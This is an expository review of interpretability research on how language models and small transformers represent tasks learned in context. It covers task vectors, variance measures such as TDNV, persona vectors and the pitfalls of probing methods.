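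These results weaken the case for inferring from a poor fit that a task is not encoded. A researcher who fitted the hidden states for a new die with the three frequent tasks' vectors would get an R² near 0. Yet the model predicts the die well, and directions perpendicular to those vectors linearly encode running statistics of the context, such as token counts. The poor fit rules out only one proposed code for the task. Before concluding that the task is not encoded, the researcher should check the model's predictions and try fitting other targets, such as the counts.

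A second theorem partly explains why hidden states leave the plane. New dice can differ in five independent ways, because their six probabilities must sum to one, but a plane has only two dimensions. It can't hold as many well-separated points as a five-dimensional region of the same width. If the later layers turn nearby hidden states into similar predictions, a model that predicts all these dice accurately may need to place some hidden states outside the plane. The theorem guarantees a substantial distance from the plane only when the dice can differ in many more independent ways than the plane has dimensions. Here the numbers are five and two, so the guaranteed distance may be small. The theorem also doesn't imply that the new directions are perpendicular to the plane.

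### A high residual in a model that predicts well

The model trained on the bracket problem has a high residual variance ratio and a loss close to the lowest possible. To generate a sequence, the researchers pick one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets and draw random background tokens. Each position has a 25% chance of receiving the next bracket instead of its background token.

Yan and colleagues measured what fraction of the hidden state's variance remained at each bracket after accounting for the task and the last three brackets. This residual variance ratio was nearly 1 at positions where the model had to match a bracket with a distant one, and nearly 0 elsewhere.

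The high values mostly reflect differences between bracket sequences, not noise. When the researchers grouped hidden states by the full sequence of brackets so far, only about 3% of the variance remained. Grouping by the number of open brackets still waiting for a partner left 58% to 84%. Many sequences share the same number. After seven brackets, for example, there are 35 possible sequences but only four possible numbers (1, 3, 5 and 7). Hidden states differ between sequences that share a number, so a high ratio may mean that the researcher chose the wrong factors.

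The paper's description of the grouping is hard to reconcile with these figures. The task is the whole bracket string, so the task and the number of brackets so far determine every earlier bracket. Grouping by task should therefore leave no more variance than grouping by the earlier brackets, which leaves about 3%. The values near 1 would make more sense if the groups depended only on the last three brackets.

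Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a compact summary of the context. In Markov chains where the next token depends on up to ten earlier ones, the four properties still held when contexts were grouped by all of those tokens. But if all bracket strings are equally likely, a compact summary does exist, because the number of unmatched brackets and the number of brackets so far are enough to predict the next bracket as well as possible. In that case, the model stores more than it needs.

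### When a single task vector forms

A model trained on three tasks only has to distinguish those three, but in the regression experiments of *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, every training prompt has newly drawn weights. Following Hendel and colleagues, the researchers copied a hidden state from a prompt with examples into a query without examples. In a three-layer model, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a prediction without task information.

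This result relied on 50 prompts per task. With one prompt, the copied state did no better than a random prediction, and the error fell steadily as the number of prompts grew. In a plot of the hidden states, the states for three different tasks form distinct groups by the third layer, but the groups still overlap considerably, which may be why one prompt is not enough.

Several design choices affected whether a usable vector formed:

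- **Prompt format:** The vector formed only when inputs and outputs alternated directly, with a placeholder token at the start. When the researchers put an extra token between each input and its output, four extraction methods all failed. Pretrained models often store the task at such a token, perhaps because they have learned what an arrow means.
- **Depth:** Shallower models had clearer task vectors. In regression models with five or six layers, no single layer consistently held the task.
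- **Width:** Increasing the number of coordinates from 64 to 256 made the vector less distinct in regression. In a problem with nine rules for shifting and scaling whole numbers, it made the vector more distinct.
- **Attention span:** Limiting attention to the last few tokens produced more stable task vectors, but slightly worse predictions from ordinary prompts.

The researchers suggest that larger regression models compute the answer directly from the examples, without storing the weights at an intermediate step. In eight-layer models with ordinary training, copied states performed near chance, even though the models could solve the task from examples. Failure to find a single task vector is therefore not evidence that a model can't do the task.

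The researchers encouraged task vectors by adding a term to the training loss. They copied the hidden state from a chosen layer into a bare query and penalized the resulting error. Copied states then performed about as well as prompts with examples, provided the chosen layer was in the middle or later. This shows that an eight-layer transformer can store the task in one vector, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily lead it to do so. The extra term also helped when the rule changed partway through a prompt, but the regression models performed worse when the researchers scaled up the weights and inputs.

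This doesn't necessarily conflict with the clear task vectors in Yan and colleagues' 16-layer regression model, which had only three tasks to distinguish. Their editing experiment also changed only the task component of the hidden state, whereas here the copied state had to replace all the examples.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, also found that methods developed for text can fail on regression. They gave small regression transformers prompts longer than any in training, which makes the models' predictions worse. Adding function vectors or a similar kind of vector did not restore accuracy. Their own method did better by adding a weighted sum of attention-head outputs at each layer, with weights learned by gradient descent. Because they trained the weights on the overlong prompts, the improvement shows that a helpful correction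 exists, but not that the model normally stores the task in this form.

### Tracking a hidden cause across alphabets

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested whether a model can update its belief correctly in a case left out of its training. Their sequences consist of triplets of symbols. Each triplet has a cause, which is + or − with equal probability, and two effects, which each match the cause with probability p. The three symbols appear in random order.

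The three alphabets have six symbols each, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. The paper uses "context" to mean an alphabet and its value of p, not the preceding text. In one alphabet, the researchers never trained the model to predict the cause after both effects, so it could learn this step only from the other two alphabets. They trained 45 models, 15 for each choice of held-out alphabet. Each had two layers, hidden states with 16 coordinates and 4,051 adjustable values.

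With p = 0.8, one + effect makes the odds of a + cause 4 to 1. A second + effect multiplies the odds by 4 again, giving 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the second effect is − instead, the odds return to even. On a log scale, each effect adds or subtracts one unit of evidence (log 4), so the ideal belief after one or two effects is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units. In the held-out case, the models' predictions were about ten times further from the ideal (in KL divergence) than they were overall, but still far better than a random baseline.

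To find the mechanism, Mohammadpour and Franke examined the hidden states just after the one attention layer that affected the predictions. They averaged the states for each of the 24 possible pairs of symbols and fitted each average as a constant plus one vector per symbol. For random vectors, this fit would leave on average 13/23, or 57%, of the variance unexplained. For the real averages, it left orders of magnitude less, so the two symbols contribute almost independently.

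This fit tests whether averages are additive, and it doesn't measure how much earlier triplets move the hidden state. Because it uses separate vectors for each alphabet, it shows that the same arithmetic works in all three alphabets, but not that the same direction represents the belief in each.

Each symbol's contribution is between 0.54 and 0.57 times its size when the symbol appears alone, so the layer roughly averages the two symbols. Averaging preserves the direction of the evidence but not its amount, so two + effects give about the same position on the belief coordinate as one, and opposite effects cancel. The coordinate therefore has three values where the ideal belief has five. If prompts with one effect and prompts with two matching effects are equally common, the best linear fit from this coordinate predicts 1.5 units where the correct values are 1 and 2. The fit's R² is 0.9 even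 if the model's final predictions are perfect.

The model recovers the amount of evidence in its final normalization step, which divides the hidden state by its size. Much of the hidden state encodes which of the three variables have appeared. The vectors for the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third and points in the opposite direction. The hidden state therefore shrinks after the second effect, and dividing by the smaller size amplifies the belief. In the held-out alphabet, the drop in squared size was only 67% as large, and the models' beliefs were accurate after one effect but too weak after two matching ones.

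The researchers also moved the hidden state along the belief coordinate and measured the model's predictions for both the cause and the remaining effect. With p = 0.8, a model that assigns 80% to a + cause should assign 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% to a + for the remaining effect. The two predictions changed together closely in line with Bayes' rule, and the match was best for p = 0.9. An edit that only made the symbol for a + cause more likely would probably not change the prediction for the remaining effect by the right amount.

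## What do the measures show in pretrained language models?

To study pretrained models, researchers choose simple tasks themselves, demonstrate them in prompts and compare the hidden states across layers and models.

### Variation by layer

Jiang and colleagues measured TDNV, which divides within-task variance by the squared distance between task means, for ten tasks. In five of them, the model is given a letter and must copy it, convert it to uppercase, or give the previous letter, the next letter or the one after that. In the other five, it is given a list and must give the list's length, its first or last element, or either of those elements in uppercase. The main model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which handles such symbolic tasks well.

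TDNV fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. The curve had this U shape for the letter tasks, the list tasks and all ten tasks together. The same shape appeared in three other transformer families (Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J). It also appeared in Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention, so the pattern doesn't depend on attention.

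Jiang and colleagues compared TDNV with two accuracy scores to find out what the hidden states contain at each depth. Task-vector accuracy is the score in the transplant test of Hendel and colleagues. Early-exit accuracy is the score when the model's output step is applied directly to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. Task-vector accuracy moved in the opposite direction to TDNV. Early-exit accuracy stayed low while TDNV fell and climbed quickly while TDNV rose.

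TDNV was lowest at the layer where transplants worked best. Finding that layer normally requires a transplant test at every layer, whereas computing TDNV requires only the saved hidden states. The match also suggests that the low point reflects information the model can use, which a low TDNV alone would not show.

The U shape comes from training. Jiang and colleagues checked this with Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies from different stages of its training. TDNV was flat across all layers when the model had its random initial weights, and the U deepened as training went on.

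### Why variation rises again in late layers

The later layers have to turn a rule into a specific answer. Suppose half of the prompts for the next-letter task end with the query "c" and half with "m". A middle layer can hold nearly the same vector for all of them, but the model has to output "d" for one half and "n" for the other, so the last layer's hidden states split into two groups. Within-task variance goes up even though the model has applied the rule correctly every time. Transplants from late layers fail because a state that already contains the answer "n" doesn't help the model answer the query "c".

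This can't fully explain the late rise in the letter tasks, because all their prompts had the same query, so every prompt for a given task had the same right answer. Different examples may leave the model more or less confident, which changes the final hidden state even if the top answer stays the same. The task means may also move closer together, if the model's vectors for "d" and "C" differ less than its vectors for the two rules. TDNV is a ratio, so the curve doesn't show whether the spread within tasks grew or the distances between task means shrank.

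The task has not been lost in either case. For the query "c", the five letter tasks have five different answers (c, C, b, d and e), so a hidden state that contains the right answer also identifies the task. When the query varies, the answer alone no longer identifies the task, because "d" could be the letter after "c", a copy of "d" or the letter before "e". A decoder applied to the last layer could then fail to identify the task even when the model answers every prompt correctly.

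### Model size and wrong examples

In Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, larger models reached a lower minimum TDNV. They were also more accurate, both with examples in the prompt and with a transplanted task vector. All Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in training text can't explain the trend. The largest of these models is small by current standards.

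Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the examples with incorrect input-output pairs. Accuracy barely changed until about 40% of the examples were wrong, then dropped rapidly. TDNV rose steadily with the share of wrong examples, and the U shape disappeared when all of them were wrong.

The researchers link the 40% threshold to the minimum TDNV, which stays below 1 up to that point. They take a value below 1 to mean that within-task variance is smaller than the distance between tasks. But under their definition, TDNV for five tasks is a sum of 20 terms, so a total of 1 means an average of 0.05 per pair, with within-task variance about a twentieth of the squared distance between tasks. Even a value of 1 per pair would not mean that the tasks overlap, because the spread can lie in directions that don't separate them. The rise in TDNV is consistent with the loss of accuracy, but 1 is not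 a meaningful threshold.

A wrong example did more damage near the end of the prompt. TDNV, measured at the arrow in each example, rose most at the example right after the wrong one, then declined as more correct examples followed. When the error is in the last few examples, few correct ones follow it, so TDNV has little room to decline.

### Bias and variance of task vectors

More examples lowered TDNV in every layer. To analyse this effect, Jiang and colleagues split the hidden state h from a prompt with K examples into three parts:

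h = μ(∞) + [μ(K) − μ(∞)] + [h − μ(K)]

Here μ(K) is the task's mean hidden state with K examples, and μ(∞) is the mean it would approach with unlimited examples. The first bracket is the bias, which remains after averaging over prompts. The second is the deviation of an individual prompt, and its mean squared length is the variance. In the layer with the lowest TDNV, the variance and the length of the bias both shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K.

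A simplified attention layer that averages over the examples and the query would produce the same rates. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, the query contributes 0, and each of the K examples contributes 1 plus independent noise with variance 1. The average then has a bias of magnitude 1/(K + 1) and a variance of K/(K + 1)².

| Examples | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
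| 3 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.059 |

Nearly all of the error that remains with 15 examples is variance, which within-task variance measures. With no examples, the variance is 0, so all of the error is bias, as in the earlier case where every prompt had the same vector.

Two further results fit the averaging account. Transplanting a task's mean vector worked better than transplanting vectors from individual prompts, as expected if the deviations from the mean are mostly noise. Lengthening prompts by repeating examples didn't change TDNV or accuracy much, which also fits, because repeated examples add no independent noise to average out. The proof covers only one simplified layer, though, so it doesn't show that a full model computes its task vectors by averaging.

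### Word tasks in twelve models

Yan and colleagues looked for the geometry of their toy models in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, including translation into French, antonyms, past tenses and capital cities. They put 20 examples in each prompt and saved the hidden state at the colon after the query word. They built one task vector per task from 100 prompts. Then they measured how much of the variation in hidden states from 60 new prompts per task lay in the space spanned by the 12 task vectors.

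This share, an R², rose through the early layers, peaked at between 0.51 and 0.70 about 41% to 71% of the way through the model, and then declined. The task space has at most 11 independent directions, so an R² above 0.5 is far higher than chance would give. Even at the peak, up to half of the variation was due to other factors, such as the query word.

The weights on the task vectors gave a much clearer result than the R². Using a smaller set of five tasks, Yan and colleagues checked whether the largest weight belonged to the right task. It did for 18% to 32% of prompts after one example, close to the 20% expected from guessing. This rose to at least 97% after four examples and 100% in every model after all 20. Yet one of these models, Llama 3 8B, got the first token of the answer right only 8% of the time on the median task. So a model can recognize a task without performing it well, though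 the low score may partly reflect how the prompts were formatted.

Each task also had an unnatural variant. Some variants changed the input word, for example by doubling it ("run" became "runrun"). Others changed the answer by spelling it backwards or replacing letters with similar-looking digits. In 11 of the models, the R² for these variants was at most 0.12, so their hidden states were nearly orthogonal to the task space. The variants were still possible to solve, since Qwen2.5-7B got 33% to 73% of answers right on the three for which the paper reports accuracy.

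The exception was Gemma-3-4B, with an R² of 0.70 for the natural tasks and 0.41 for the variants. Ordinary sentences that set no task scored 0.38 in this model and close to 0 in most of the others. Gemma's variants therefore scored only 0.04 above ordinary sentences, much like those in the other models. Without this baseline, Gemma would have seemed to encode the variants in the same space as the natural tasks. Yan and colleagues note that Gemma's hidden states share a large common direction whatever the input, but they don't try to explain the exception.

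The near-orthogonality may not be specific to unnatural tasks. The 12 vectors included one for each natural task but none for the variants, so a thirteenth natural task might also have scored low. Leaving one natural task out of the set and measuring its R² would test this.

### Personas

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues used personas as the tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements typical of one of three personas (psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness), followed by "Another statement about myself:". They built a vector for each persona from prompts with 128 statements, then fitted the hidden states from new prompts as mixtures of the three vectors, much as in the toy models. The table shows the results for psychopathy in layer 6, averaged over three sequences of statements.

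| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| R² | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The method fixes the starting weight at 1/3, since the prompt without statements is the same for every persona, but it does not fix the rise to 0.95. The other two personas and a Qwen model gave similar results. However, the three persona vectors account for little of the variation until the prompt is long. At 16 statements, the weight is already 0.60, but R² is only 0.16.

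Yan and colleagues interpret the weight as the model's belief about the persona, and they call the evidence qualitative because no exact posterior exists for comparison. One of their tests suggests that the weight behaves more like an average over the statements. They mixed statements from two personas in prompts of 32 statements, and the weight on psychopathy rose almost in proportion to its share of the statements (correlation 0.985). Suppose each statement favours its own persona by 2 to 1, and a prompt has 24 statements for psychopathy and 8 for interest in science. If a single persona wrote them all, the odds would favour psychopathy by 2¹⁶ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1. The posterior for psychopathy would then be almost exactly 1, whereas the weight would be about three quarters. The weight could still be a belief if the model assumes that the speaker can be a blend of personas.

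The researchers also tested the model with questions about whether it would make a given statement. The weight on the persona correlated at 0.92 with how strongly the model favoured the answer consistent with that persona. Both quantities increase with the number of examples, which alone produces a high correlation.

The study's evidence from pretrained models is all observational, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. When they edited the weights in the toy models, the predictions changed to match. They did not run this test for word tasks or personas, so those results don't show that the models use the weights.

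### Instructions and examples

The prompts in these experiments all conveyed the task in one way, usually through examples. A user can also state the task directly, which may change accuracy a lot. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same set of antonym questions varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. The study compared instructions with examples on 17 simple tasks, mainly in the instruction-tuned version of that model.

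The researchers translated the output of each attention head into the ten vocabulary items it favoured most. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words that describe the task. For example, one head produced words such as "cities" and "towns" for two styles of prompt, "The capital city of Japan is" and a list of countries with their capitals. A head qualified if, in at least 10% of the prompts of one style, at least one of its ten items matched a list of task words. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were found in both styles.

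The same head can produce different outputs in different prompts, so the researchers also tested the outputs. They averaged the outputs over prompts of one style, scaled up the average and inserted it into bare queries such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not improve it. Inserting the outputs recovered 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task, so for some tasks these heads are only a small part of the mechanism.

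Prompts differ mainly in how strongly these heads respond. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of them, and more weakly. Replacing these heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones corrected some of the wrong answers. This resembles the earlier example in which the task moves the hidden state in the same direction for both wordings but by different amounts. Such differences in strength increase within-task variance, but a linear classifier may still identify the task correctly for a prompt that the model gets wrong.

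In some failures, the examples in the prompt also fit a second task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the producer, so the correct answer is Dodge. But North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the model answered "America". Across prompts with such ambiguous examples, the attention heads for naming producers responded more weakly than in unambiguous prompts, and those for naming countries more strongly. The average hidden state for such prompts could lie between two tasks, and high within-task variance could come from prompts that the model treated as different tasks. The researchers describe this part as exploratory.

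Function vectors, the sums of attention-head outputs that Todd and colleagues introduced, suggest much less sharing between instructions and examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) selected the 20 heads that did most to restore correct answers, once for instructions and once for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Four is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance for two sets of 20 among 1,024 heads. Adding both function vectors to a query usually worked better than adding one, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both.

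The 73% and the four out of 20 are compatible because they refer to different heads. One study selected heads whose outputs name the task, and the other selected heads by their effect on the answer. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations*, the two kinds of heads are largely distinct.

Selecting heads for low variation across formats gives yet another set of heads. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven tasks as open questions in English, as open questions in another language and as multiple-choice questions. A task's function vector from open questions was nearly orthogonal to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. The researchers then chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever the task was the same, and called the sum of those outputs a concept vector. In each of four models, the top 20 heads for function vectors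 and the top 20 for concept vectors had at most four heads in common.

The two vectors also had different effects. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in the query "salty". The table shows which token's probability rose the most when they added each antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
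|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the task. The concept vector was more consistent across formats, but across tasks it usually had a weaker effect than a function vector from the matching format, and it had little effect on queries without examples. Its similarity across formats is partly a result of the method, because Opiełka and colleagues selected its heads for that similarity, but its effects on the output are independent evidence. A part of the model that varies little across formats may therefore encode the task well without being the main cause of the answer.

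### Variation within concepts and relations between them

The same contrast between variation and stability appears for single words. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studies 23 pretrained models from six families. It separately measures how one word's hidden state varies across contexts and how different words relate to one another in the same context.

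The effect of context was measured by placing about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: …") and in five others, about such things as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its hidden state in one of these other sentences minus its hidden state in the neutral one. If words have different displacements in the same context, word and context interact.

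The displacements differed greatly between words. The first principal component, the direction in which the displacements vary most, explained only 7% to 15% of their variance, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. However, principal component analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first, so this result concerns only the differences between words. Their other measure, the mean squared angle between the displacements and their central direction, was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of about 38° to 50°. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space would be about 90° apart. This suggests that a context has a substantial common effect on all words as well as a different effect on each.

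The word-specific part of the displacement correlated with aspects of the word's meaning. Displacements of concrete words stayed closer to the common direction than those of abstract words, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The rank correlations were modest, mostly between −0.2 and −0.4.

Hu and colleagues compared models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities and equals 1 when they match up to overall scale. At the same relative depth, CKA was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, both for one word across contexts and for different words in one context. The displacements also matched across models. They predicted how a word would move in one model from a weighted average of other words' displacements in that model, taking the weights from Qwen2.5-7B. These predictions were better than those made with shuffled weights.

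Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because their relations to one another stay consistent even as context shifts each concept's representation. Their comparisons show that different models agree on these relations in a given context, but not whether the relations within one model stay the same when the context changes. Distances between words are preserved if a new context shifts every word's hidden state by the same vector, but they generally change if the shifts differ. A word's hidden state could therefore vary widely across contexts without changing how words relate to one another, or vary only slightly and still have different nearest neighbours.

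## Does a low error show that the model has learned or uses the task?

A researcher who concludes from a low decoding error on new prompts that the model has learned the task is assuming that the probe didn't memorize the answers and that it detected the task rather than something correlated with it, such as prompt length. To conclude that the model uses the task, the researcher must also assume that later layers depend on this information.

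### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

Shuffling labels among individual examples does not reveal whether a probe has memorized something that appears in both the training and test data. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so if the hidden states identify the word, the probe could memorize a tag for each one and score well without any grammatical information.

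*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorize in this way. In its control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of 45 tags and keeps that tag wherever it occurs. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent.

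| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have gotten most of its score by memorizing. Linear probes memorize less, though their 71.2% accuracy on random tags is still high.

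Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It was more selective there because its control accuracy was about six points lower. That may only mean that words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the result doesn't establish that this layer encodes grammar better.

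Later work criticized the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that random tags fixed for each word do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains labels by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on a control task, 19.8 points below its score on real tags. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that hidden states can't encode random labels. A control tag depends only on the word, so hidden states that identify the word already determine the tag.

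Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to predict the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. If they share a probe, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels is

bits = −(sum of log₂ of the probability assigned to each correct label)

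Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits if the probability is 0.9. The description length also has to account for the probe, since otherwise memorizing the labels would add nothing to it. In one method, the online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per tag. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on these labels, use it to encode and decode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and repeat. If the probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early blocks take more bits. The variational code instead counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights.

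The table compares accuracy with online code length for a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. That vector determines the word's control tag but not always its real tag, so accuracy is higher on the control task. The real tags still take far fewer bits to encode, because they follow a pattern that the probe can learn from little data. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of them, but the code length was shorter on the real task for all ten.

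They also compared ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random. In a separate part-of-speech test on layer 1, the trained network was only slightly more accurate than the random one (97.8% against 95.7%), but its online code was much shorter (192 against 294 kbits). Code length is not always reliable, however. In a layer 2 test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8 kbits), even though the trained network had higher accuracy and a shorter online code.

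*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents control tasks and selectivity as the way to check a probe. With hidden states from prompts, a probe can often memorize the task or subject rather than the word. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, showed this by dividing 16 exam subjects into two groups alphabetically. This grouping is meaningless, so a probe should not be able to predict it for a new subject. When they tested a probe on new questions from the same subjects, it scored 0.80 on macro-F1, a measure that gives both groups equal weight and is about 0.5 for guessing. When they held out whole subjects, the score fell to 0.57, which was not significantly above chance.

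### Could the fit track surface features?

Holding out whole subjects doesn't help if the groups differ in some superficial way. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad mainly studied whether language models process knowledge questions and reasoning questions differently. From MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, they took eight knowledge subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, and eight reasoning subjects, such as formal logic and college mathematics. They recorded the last hidden state of each prompt, along with the attention and perceptron outputs, in every layer of five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters.

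Linear probes tested on subjects excluded from training identified the kind of question with a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.81. To test significance, the researchers repeated the procedure, including the choice of layer, for all 12,870 ways of assigning eight of the 16 subjects to each group. The result for the real grouping was significant in all five models.

A probe given only the frequencies of short character sequences in the prompt did nearly as well, scoring 0.755. Under matched settings, probes on the models' internal vectors scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher, and the difference was not significant in any model. Those probes' success could therefore come from differences in vocabulary between the two kinds of question, which any model has to represent to process the text.

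The researchers also controlled for six simple features of the prompt: the number of tokens, characters, lines, words and answer options, and a measure of how varied the words are. They predicted the internal vectors from these features with a linear map, subtracted the prediction and ran the probes again. They did this for MMLU and for ten subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with up to ten answer options. On MMLU-Pro, four of the five models had between 70 and 92 sites (combinations of layer and component) with significant probe scores before the adjustment and none after it. On MMLU, four of the five models still had significant scores after the adjustment.

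The results do not establish that the MMLU-Pro probes measured only prompt length. Length alone did not significantly predict the grouping there, and most of the results on MMLU survived even though the difference in length was large. In one of the models, MMLU knowledge questions averaged 179 tokens and reasoning questions 135. A modest drop in the scores could also make all the significant MMLU-Pro sites lose significance at once. Ten subjects allow only 126 distinct splits into equal groups, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. In a model with 32 layers, at least 16 of the 96 sites had to be at or near this minimum before any could count as significant.

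Subtracting features can also remove part of what the researcher is looking for. If reasoning questions tend to be shorter than knowledge questions, subtracting the part of the hidden state that length predicts will also remove some of the difference between reasoning and knowledge, whatever its cause. The adjustment shows that a result depends on variation correlated with the features, but not that the features caused the result.

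Adjusting more broadly for the prompt's wording, with 64 text features, lowered the MMLU scores by 11 to 19 points. None of the five results then met the study's threshold of p < 0.01, though four had p < 0.05. To see what this test could detect, the researchers planted a difference between two arbitrary groups of subjects by shifting the vectors at one site in one model along a random direction. They did this for ten directions.

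| Size of the planted shift, in standard deviations | Directions detected |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 |

A shift of two standard deviations is large enough that, if the values are normally distributed, someone who knew the right direction could sort 84% of the prompts correctly with a single threshold. But the probe has to find that direction from a small number of subjects, which also differ in many other directions. A related test that included the choice of site missed all ten directions even at four standard deviations. So the study undermines the claim that these probe scores reveal a common signature of reasoning, but it can't rule out that one exists.

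Measures of variation have the same problem. The study chose sites with the highest ratio of the squared distance between the two group means to the sum of the variances within the groups. For a single pair of groups, this ratio is 1 ÷ (2 × TDNV), so the highest ratio corresponds to the lowest TDNV (computed after discarding the directions with the least spread). Longer prompts in one group can lower TDNV by moving the means apart. The choice of site was also unstable, changing in all five models under a version of the ratio that is less sensitive to stretching.

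### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Suppose the hidden states are the four points (±3, ±1), where the first coordinate encodes the task but later layers use only the second. A probe identifies the task without error, yet the model's output would be the same if the first coordinate were always 0. A decoding fit cannot reveal this because it does not involve the later layers.

The difference matters in pretrained models. Li and colleagues trained decoders to recognize 14 tasks, writing each example as a question line starting with "Q:" and an answer line starting with "A:". After the first complete example, the decoders identified the task almost perfectly at every format token, including the letters, colons and line break. Accuracy stayed high for nine list tasks with the same vocabulary, so differences in wording can't fully explain this accuracy.

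They then copied hidden states from these tokens to the same tokens in prompts without examples. For most tasks, only the state at the last colon, just before the answer, made the model perform the task. States from the other tokens gave an accuracy close to zero. So the task can be read from the hidden states through most of the prompt, but copying a state transfers the task mainly at the point where the model is about to answer.

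Prompts that combine several tasks show the same timing. In one, the model had to turn "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes", which takes an antonym, a capital city and a French translation. The state from the colon before the answer produced only the antonym. Copying states from the commas between the answers restored 20% to 46% of the answers directly after them, depending on the model. Copying the colon's state to the commas restored less than 1%.

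Readable and transferable information still overlap. Li and colleagues fitted classifiers at the other format tokens, and these classifiers also recognized the task at the last colon, perfectly for most tasks and about 75% of the time for list tasks. States from the colon after "Q" could partly restore the task when the researchers inserted them at the last colon instead of their original position. A transplant may therefore fail because the state was inserted in the wrong place, even if the state contains usable information.

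A successful transplant shows that a hidden state at that layer and position is enough to make the rest of the model perform the task. It does not show that the model depends on that state in ordinary prompts, where later layers can still use the examples through attention. It also does not show which part of the state was responsible, because the transplant copies the whole state.

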